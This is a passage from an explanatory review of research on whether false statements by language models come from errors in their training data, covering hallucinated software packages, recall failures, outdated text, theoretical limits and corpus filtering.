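- Type C: the data contained neither, and the model over-generalised.

Type B is a data error, and types A and C are model errors. However, a claim can be both type A and type B. A corpus may hold news articles saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites saying that he was born in Kenya. If a model answers Kenya, a search of the corpus will find support for both labels. The share of each type therefore depends on how the researcher counts such cases.

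### What the search found

Ravichander and colleagues traced errors in only part of the benchmark, including 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state ever had a senator who attended a given college. The right answer is always no, so a model that says yes has to name a senator and give that person a false education. For the Llama models, the senator's real college was usually in the corpus. These look like model errors, but the questions are unusual because answering them properly means checking every senator a state has had, which is harder than recalling where one person studied.

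The meetings task asks about people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and counted one as type B if both names appeared anywhere in a single document. Even by this generous test, few of the meetings had support in the data.

The benchmark's results are another reason to attribute these errors to the models rather than the data. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 described an impossible meeting in 27% of its answers, while the 7-billion and 70-billion versions almost never did. Meta pretrained all three on the same text, so that text cannot explain the difference.

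When a model summarizes an article, the facts are in its input. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from the better models and found that the model had misread the article in 83 and added outside information in 17. Eleven of those 17 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. The researchers then looked at 50 more of OLMo 7B's errors, sampled ten related training documents for each added fact they could check, and found no source for any of those facts. An unsupported statement can still be true, because this task counts any fact missing from the article as an error.

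The evidence from simplified texts is weaker. Of 49 errors in which the model introduced a checkable term, 65.3% used a term that appears in the pretraining data, but this does not show that the false claim itself appears there. If a model replaces "stroke" with "heart attack", for example, the new term appears on many accurate web pages.

### Invented software packages

Python programmers install outside code in packages, mostly from a public index. Coding assistants sometimes import a package that the index does not list, and an attacker can register the missing name and publish malicious code under it. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the package names that eight models had invented.

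| Model | Corpus searched | Names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Only OLMo's developers had published its training data, so the lowest figure, 38%, is the only one that comes from a model's own corpus. The other corpora are stand-ins, including OpenWebText, which imitates the web text used to train GPT-2, a much older model. The samples are also small. If the 29 names from Llama 3 70B were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 85%.

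To see why the names were in the data, the researchers read matching documents for five names per model. Some names referred to files in a programmer's own project. Others referred to retired packages, packages listed in the index under another name, or classes or functions inside another package. Still others came from programs in other languages. None of these explanations involves false text. For example, a page that shows a programmer importing a file from their own folder is accurate, but a model makes an error when it copies that line into a program for somebody else.

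Some of the names were probably not errors. The researchers' examples include `rest_framework`, the correct name to import for a web toolkit that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. A program that imports it will run if the toolkit is installed.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 almost 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the package names against the live indexes for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Earlier versions of his count had wrongly included names from correct import statements. Of the 121 Python names he had listed as inventions shared by all five models, 26 came only from such statements. Removing these names changed the results considerably and was the largest correction for every model.

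HALoGEN's search also lacks a baseline. The examples include `container` and `my_class`, which any large corpus that includes code will contain. Interpreting the 38% requires knowing how often the same search finds equally plausible names that no model has invented. If it found those about as often, the matches would not be evidence that the data caused the errors.

Similar mistakes across models might suggest a common source in the data. In Churilov's corrected results, all five models invented the same 104 package names. He offers two explanations, which his experiment cannot tell apart. Different developers may train on the same tutorials, which may refer to a package by an informal name, or each model may extend a naming convention too far. Some but not all of the models invented another 2,178 names. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character,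 as one would expect if models often reproduce a real name with a small error.

At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to packages that the indexes removed for containing malware. The models may have learned these names from pages written before the removals, which would make outdated data the cause. But malware authors often choose names that resemble those of popular packages, so a model could also produce one by misspelling the real name.

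*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found a clearer case of models misapplying accurate text. Packages in the Rust programming language are called crates, and many of the crates that models invented were real modules of Rust's standard library. The study suggests that models carry over a pattern from Python, where modules and packages use similar import statements. If so, the error comes from accurate text about two languages, and fact-checking the training data would not remove it.

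### Facts a model has learned but does not recall

Outsiders can't search the training data of current commercial assistants, so recent studies of these systems mostly test whether a model that answers wrongly has learned the right answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage from the article, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage. Two asked for the answer directly, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answered each question eight times and had to be right more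 than half the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. However, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Obscure facts were usually stored too, but they were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones. When it answered immediately, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited articles and 84.6% of those from popular ones.

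Missing knowledge mattered more in smaller models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. The split between not learning a fact and not recalling it therefore depends on the size of the model, even for the same facts.

The experiment excludes most data errors by design. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change over time and discarded any fact for which a web search returned more than one answer, which removes outdated facts and many that sources dispute. They also took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training and often upweight. The results are good evidence that strong models make many errors on facts they have stored, but they can't show what share of all errors comes from bad text. The test of knowledge is also strict, because one failed question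 out of four counts as a failure to recall the fact.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used a simpler test on two models with 8 and 12 billion weights. When a model got a trivia question wrong, they asked it again with different wording, instructions and temperatures. They called the error recoverable if any attempt produced the right answer. The table shows how the errors divided when they used about ten variations of each question.

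| Instructions | Recoverable | Never right, always confident | Never right, sometimes unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Some attempts invite "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The share of confident errors that no rewording fixed fell from 36% to 4% because of one added instruction, which did not change what the models knew.

The recoverable share probably overstates what the models had learned. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right each time, and its guesses are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the models answered a typical recoverable question correctly in only 13–17% of attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not give the answer away, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

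Automatic marking can exaggerate recall failures too. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but that software comparing exact wording marked wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the later answer differed only in format or length. A prompt with four worked examples restored the right answer in 90% of cases. Calderon and colleagues used language models to judge the answers, which should avoid most of this problem.

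*HACK* (2025), an earlier study, also separates hallucinations that occur without the relevant knowledge from those that occur despite it, and finds both in several models and datasets. Both kinds are model errors if the training text was accurate. A fact may be missing from the weights because the corpus lacked it or mentioned it too rarely, or because the model was too small to store it.

### False, corrected and outdated text

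A few studies start from known errors in training data and check whether models repeat them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used mistakes that an official body later corrected. For instance, the French version of a European Union directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and a correction changed this to two. In a public collection of EU law used for training, 1,989 of the 2,082 mistakes he could check (95.5%) were still uncorrected.

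Gracia wrote 59 questions on serious corrections to published texts and asked five models to answer them without giving the models any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the original mistake, 70 gave the corrected version, 167 gave neither and one admitted ignorance. If all 167 were wrong, only about a quarter of the wrong answers matched the published mistake.

Even that quarter is not clearly due to the data. Among answers that gave either the mistake or the correction, 45% gave the mistake, which is close to chance. Gracia also showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models tended to pick whichever came second. When the versions had dates and a label marking the correction, those four chose correctly 99–100% of the time. Without this information, the models evidently did not know which text was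 in force. An AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a person reviewed only a few examples, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Training data can also include retracted research. Gracia estimates that a large corpus of scientific papers in Dolma contains about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted. For 79% of a sample of these papers, the corpus contained no mention of the retraction. He did not test whether models repeat the papers' findings.

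Outdated text accounts for a different share of false claims. When Elbadry and colleagues tested models on jobs and ownership that had changed since training, between 14% and 48% of the wrong answers named a former holder or owner, depending on the model. Most of the rest were invented.

False claims are much easier to trace to bad data when the training set is a small fine-tuning dataset. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model that became less reliable after training on answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote and nobody fact-checked. The study examined four of the model's errors and found all four in the training answers in the same form. Those answers also listed Brazil, which is not in the Commonwealth, as eligible for Commonwealth scholarships. Four errors are too few to estimate what share of hallucinations comes from bad data, but the link to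 the data is far more convincing here than a match in a corpus of billions of pages, because the model became less reliable after training on this particular text.

### Why there is no single percentage

The main cause varies by subject, and so does the quality of the evidence.

| Domain | Dominant cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Popular myths | False text that many people repeat | Moderate: the TruthfulQA results fit imitation, but nobody searched the corpora |
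| Software packages | Real names misapplied, and invention | Weak to moderate: only OLMo's own corpus was available, and there was no baseline |
| Senators' colleges | Failure to use accurate text | Moderate: mostly stand-in corpora |
| Impossible meetings | Invention | Fairly strong: the two names rarely appear together |
| Summaries | Misreading the text supplied | Strong: researchers compared the statements with the articles |
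| Stable facts from Wikipedia, strongest models | Failure to recall stored facts | Fairly strong, but the test excludes most data errors |
| Office-holders and owners that changed, small models | Invention, then outdated answers | Moderate: clear counts, but many obscure subjects |
| Corrected legal texts | Unclear | Weak: 59 questions and a result close to chance |

The overall share of hallucinations caused by bad data depends on what people ask. Suppose data errors cause 5% of an assistant's mistakes in summaries and 50% of its mistakes in package names. If four-fifths of its mistakes occur in summaries, data errors cause 14% of the total. If four-fifths occur in package names, they cause 41%. A benchmark's choice of prompts sets this mixture, and HALoGEN includes questions designed to make models fail. None of these studies drew its questions from a representative sample of ordinary use.

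The definition of hallucination can change the result just as much. Data errors cause no hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' narrow definition, but can cause a large share under HALoGEN's broader one. The package figures count as data errors only because type B includes accurate text taken out of context, and counting only false statements in the training data would give a much lower number. Kim and colleagues exclude answers in which the model expresses doubt, but only 35% of the papers they reviewed defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

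Even for one subject and one definition, finding the parts of a false claim in the corpus does not prove that the corpus caused the error. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) checked answers from OLMo 2 by searching its pretraining corpus for documents that mentioned both names in a claim. In 59–68% of the false answers this check missed, the two names appeared together, but the model had stated the wrong relationship between them. The same problem could affect any study that treats the appearance of two names together as support for a claim.

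Chang and colleagues searched for whole claims instead. Their results suggest that false text caused well under 28.5% of their model's errors on simple factual questions, unless the search missed many passages.

Gracia came closer to testing the cause. He compared a general language model with a legal version trained further on a collection that includes the uncorrected EU texts. If the extra training had taught the legal model the mistakes, it should have favoured them more often than the general model did. It preferred the mistaken passage in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that could easily be chance. Gracia therefore found no sign that the legal model had learned the errors in its training text. Both were small models of an older type, though, and one misprinted word in a long directive may leave little trace in the weights, so larger models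 could behave differently.

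## Would perfectly accurate training data stop models saying false things?

Perfectly accurate training data would not stop models from saying false things, although it would remove some false claims that are very hard to fix in any other way. Models often give wrong answers even when their training text contains the right ones, and Krestnikov's smallest model assigned a third of its probability to wrong solutions after training on an error-free corpus. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that roughly describe pretraining, a model will generate some false statements however clean its training text is.

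### Recognising errors and avoiding them

A model would never say anything false if it answered "I don't know" to every question or only recited passages from an error-free corpus. Pretraining produces neither kind of model, because its objective rewards giving some probability to everything that similar text might contain, including true statements missing from the corpus.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will generate errors if it cannot reliably recognise them. Imagine a judge who sees a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from true text and half picked at random from all plausible errors, and has to mark each one as valid or not. Any language model can do the judge's job. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

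err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong, and |V| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of true text that those statements make up.

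The judge can accept errors or reject true text. If it accepts a tenth of the plausible errors, the model gives each of those a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of its output. If the judge accepts no errors but rejects a tenth of the true text, a calibrated model gives about a tenth of its probability to statements the judge rejects. Nearly all of that goes to errors, because few of the rejected statements are true and each gets at most 1/|E|. In both cases the judge misclassifies only 5% of the mixture, which explains the factor of 2.

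Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements the judge accepts, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so further training would correct the imbalance.

### Birthdays

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

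A birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn from other people's birthdays. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the judge's threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, and it is wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the mixture. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

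Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements in a corpus are each the only one about that person, the next birthday statement from the same kind of source has roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once.

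The number of birthdays that appear only once in the corpus indicates how many others it lacks. The model does not necessarily get the ones that appear once wrong, because it could memorise them. In practice, though, a model often fails to learn a fact from one mention, and then it cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Its error rate could therefore be higher than the singleton rate.

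The exact theorem is also weaker than the rule of thumb for small collections of facts, because it subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this version, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% with a million birthday statements and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the estimate is not too pessimistic about what is possible.

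### What the proof assumes

The birthday result applies only to arbitrary facts. A model can often work out a person's native language from their birthplace, so it may get the language right even if the training data never stated it. The result also assumes that users' questions resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it fails.

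*Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic limit in an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. Removing this dependence on corpus size requires an extra assumption about how regularly the facts' probabilities are distributed. The general prediction has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the novelty of the training set changed the rate of hallucination as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

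Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word has only one. Models process tokens instead of letters, which makes letters harder to count, and correcting the corpus would not change that. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

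### Saying "I don't know"

The proof applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text, and a model need not do so. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would fail as a model of its training text, which is why they think hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

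Such a system would not be very useful, and theorists have studied what a generator must give up to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds a trade-off between how much invalid output a generator is allowed and how broad its valid output can be. These proofs concern abstract sets of strings, so they do not give an error rate for an assistant.

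Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", guessing always gives a higher expected score than declining, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

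Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should decline. At 95% confidence it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

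Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), arguing that pretraining creates a pressure towards hallucination and accuracy tests then reward unwarranted guessing. The incentive is real, but its effect on developers is harder to establish, because some accept a lower score. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues describe in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) how they taught Microsoft's phi-4 model to decline questions it could not answer. It attempted fewer and fewer questions on SimpleQA, the predecessor of SimpleQA Verified, and ended up scoring below its own base model. They kept the change because they thought it made the model better for users.

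### Invented biographies

Researchers can make training data that is closer to perfect than any real corpus by inventing the facts. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, choosing every detail at random except the city where each person worked, which depended on their employer. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted this dataset to track what a model learns during training.

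Each invented person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and current home, none of which could be deduced from the others. Software wrote the biographies from sentence templates. Some of each person's templates were kept out of training so that the test would measure knowledge and not memorised sentences. The main model had 44 million weights. At first it learned only how common each answer was across the population. Its performance then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn about, before it began to learn which details belonged to whom.

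The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. A model with no information about a person should predict the population averages, for example by giving a common employer a higher probability than a rare one. Instead, as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it made confident wrong predictions about people outside it, even though the training text contained no false statements.

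Even a well-calibrated model would almost certainly be wrong if it gave a specific birth date for someone it had not learned about. But it would assign each date a tiny probability, which software could use as a warning. Zucchet and colleagues' model was overconfident about such people, which made the warning weaker. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so a confidence threshold might catch some of the errors.

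### Correct facts that arrive late

Adding accurate facts to a finished model can also cause errors. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original biographies collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial collapse. Training on a subset of the original people did not cause this loss, which suggests that the unfamiliar names caused it, rather than further training in itself.

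A much simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that new associations overwrite old ones in the parts of the model that store facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the proportion that contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. Once it did learn them, its tendency to give wrong answers rose in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts. The training data did not need to contain false answers for this to happen.

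*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from other studies that may explain the effect. One is that a fine-tuned model answers questions it doesn't know by imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The other is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In both cases, training on correct answers can still lead a model to state things its weights do not support.

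If that is right, accuracy is not the only property that matters in fine-tuning data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared documents written by people with ones the model generated itself, after removing incorrect claims in various ways, and measured how often the fine-tuned models hallucinated. According to its subtitle, models' internal beliefs can improve factuality. This fits the earlier result, since a claim the model already believes is also a familiar one.

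### Carefully chosen corpora

No developer has a perfectly accurate corpus, but some have built unusually selective ones. The best-known are those used to train Microsoft's phi models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the data for phi-1.5, which included about 20 billion tokens of artificial textbook-style text on 20,000 selected topics. The only non-artificial text was 6 billion tokens of filtered computer code.

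The training data for phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, is less extreme. Artificial text made up 40% of the training tokens, filtered web pages 15%, rewritten web pages 15%, code 20%, and sources such as books and academic papers 10%. Abdin and colleagues tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on SimpleQA.

| Model | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
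| phi-3 (14 billion weights) | 77.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | 79.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 86.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 came close to GPT-4o on academic questions but could recall very few of the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Its score was low partly because it was trained to decline to answer and partly because of its size, since other models with 14 billion weights also did badly.

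A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the data. Researchers trained a model with 13 billion weights only on artificial text, going over each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on a programming test and 4.9 higher on a mathematics test, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the text, the TriviaQA gap narrowed to 7.7 points. The researchers also noticed that models trained only on artificial text hallucinated more.

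These results show what a narrow corpus leaves out, but they don't show how well an accurate one would work. Microsoft selected the text mainly for its reasoning and educational value, and software wrote much of it, so it may contain errors.

*It's All Training* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of accurate training data. Its corpus, SYNTH, consists of about 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked a model trained on SYNTH about 500 subjects from those articles, split its answers into individual claims, and had another model check each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported 46.0% of the claims, contradicted 10.3%, and did not settle the rest. The model therefore made mistakes even on subjects covered in its training data, although some of them may come from errors that the language models introduced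 when they wrote the corpus.

The researchers then asked questions about 600 subjects that were not in the corpus and compared the results with those of OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters that was trained on web text. Precision here is the share of checkable facts that were right.

| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model, subjects in its corpus | 20% | 82% |
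| SYNTH model, other subjects | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, the same other subjects | 7% | 81% |

If every answer contained one checkable claim, the SYNTH model would produce about 20 true and 13 false claims per 100 new subjects, and OLMoE would produce about 75 true and 18 false. The SYNTH model, which has the cleaner corpus, would produce fewer false claims mostly because it would make far fewer claims overall.

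### What filters throw away

Removing doubtful text also removes true statements that appear nowhere else. By Kalai and colleagues' argument, this leaves more facts that the model can only guess. The effect would be largest for obscure subjects, where models already recall least.

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on its latest base model, the Russian search company Yandex measured how much useful text its training data lacked. It retrieved web pages that helped answer the questions in its tests of factual knowledge, then checked whether those pages were in the data. Only 35% were in the final corpus. Filters had discarded 24%, and Yandex had never collected the other 41%.

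Yandex's filters had discarded about 41% of the pages it had collected (24 out of 59). If a filter discards each useful page independently at that rate, a fact stated on one page has a 41% chance of disappearing from the corpus. A fact stated on three pages has a 7% chance, and a fact stated on ten pages has almost no chance.

Yandex responded by revising its filters to keep more documents. It had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents, then used the labels to train two smaller classifiers. Training on documents that the better classifier rated highly but the weaker one rejected produced the most consistent gains on factual tests. The revised filters kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Revising the filters and rewriting facts in several forms contributed most to the model's improvement on factual questions.

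Adding accurate text does not always help. When Yandex added factual pages to a much larger corpus, its models sometimes did worse on factual tests than models from shorter training runs. Its researchers think this happened because each useful fact had become a smaller share of the training data. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual hallucination to the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus, not to noisy data.

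Filters can distort the mixture of subjects too. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the three largest subject categories make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value, at the expense of law, business and entertainment. Developers with enough computing power may not need to filter so heavily. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filtering seemed to stop mattering as training runs grew, although the researchers still expect it to help when computing power is limited. These filters select for general quality, and a developer who wanted a true corpus would need a filter for accuracy, which is harder to build.

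Suppose that 2% of documents contain an error, and that a fact-checking program catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the accurate ones. Out of 10,000 documents, it would remove 160 with errors and 490 without. About three-quarters of the documents it removed would be accurate, and it would probably remove unusual facts most often, because they are the hardest to confirm.

Correcting the false statements instead of deleting the documents would avoid most of this loss. The clearest test would be to pretrain one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with its errors corrected, then compare their answers. No one appears to have published a large-scale experiment of this kind.

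### The case for cleaning

False training text can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues list it as a cause under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and expect models trained on real corpora to make more errors than the minimum their formulas guarantee. They don't analyze it formally because they consider the effect obvious.

Cleaning would help most with popular myths. A model that has learned that most writers predict seven years of bad luck after a broken mirror can be perfectly calibrated to its corpus and still be wrong about mirrors. Training it to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low would not help, because its confidence in the myth is high. A larger model can learn the myth more precisely. Truthfulness scores do rise again among the larger models that Amin compared, but most of those models learned from text that still contained the myths, so something other than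 clean data must have raised their scores. Post-training can suppress a familiar myth, but only if the developers' examples or ratings favour the true answer. Correcting the corpus would also deal with myths that nobody had thought to test.

Cleaner text might also make it easier to train a model to respond "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer. Suppose a model answers only when it gives its answer a probability of at least 0.9. A myth that nearly every text repeats would pass this threshold. In a corpus without myths, most remaining errors would be guesses about missing or poorly learned facts, and these tend to have lower probabilities. The threshold would then separate true answers from false ones more reliably, although the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found shows that it would still miss some false answers.

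The evidence for this benefit is suggestive but indirect. The SYNTH model declined to answer far more often on unfamiliar subjects, but for about 20% of the questions in its main training set, the answer was a refusal, a correction of the question or a hedged reply. The researchers included these examples because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer. The examples may therefore explain more of the model's caution than the quality of its other training text does. The model's reasoning also included symbols for certainty and doubt, and its answers were less accurate when the doubt symbols outnumbered the certainty symbols. The smallest model in the family used the symbols too, but they did not predict its accuracy.

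*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removes facts about particular people, places and other entities from pretraining instead of correcting errors in the data. The resulting models depend on documents in the prompt. When a search had not returned the right document, they scored 62.7 on a measure of declining appropriately, against 54.3 for ordinary models. They also scored higher when the document was there, 89.4 against 86.1. So a model with less stored knowledge can become better at recognising missing evidence, even if nobody checks whether its training text is true.

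Surveys often make a stronger claim for curation. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) recommends strict filtering to remove misinformation and contradictions before training, and states that this significantly reduces hallucination. That is likely true for myths and other widely repeated errors, but strict filtering could easily increase hallucination about obscure facts.

Even an accurate answer in the training data can lead to a wrong one later. Yandex trained a model on questions and answers generated from search results. One example paired an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs with the correct information that a hooded crow lays four to six. When asked a similarly worded question about how long the eggs take to hatch, the model gave the number of eggs.

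### Accurate when written

In another of Yandex's training examples, the question is how old the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin is, and the answer gives his age as 40 and his date of birth as 17 September 1985. He turned 41 two months before Yandex published its report, so a model that had learned this answer correctly would now state the wrong age.

Even a perfectly accurate corpus becomes outdated as facts change. SYNTH supplements its Wikipedia articles with 130 documents, partly to cover events after the Wikipedia copy was made, and it would need further additions to stay current. Yandex leaves rapidly changing information to search and tests its base models on facts that do not change. This is sensible for a developer, but even a perfect score on those tests would not show whether a model gives outdated answers.

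Developers could delete outdated statements as well as false ones. A model would then no longer learn a former president's name alongside the current one's, which should reduce stale answers about changes before its knowledge cutoff. But it would also lose much of its knowledge of the past, and the next election would make some of the remaining text outdated.

Dating every statement that could change would preserve the history. "As of June 2026, she is the prime minister" stays true after she leaves office. But the model would still have to treat an old date as a reason to doubt that the statement is current, and models mostly failed to do this when Ahmed and colleagues gave them outdated medical and legal advice with the year attached.
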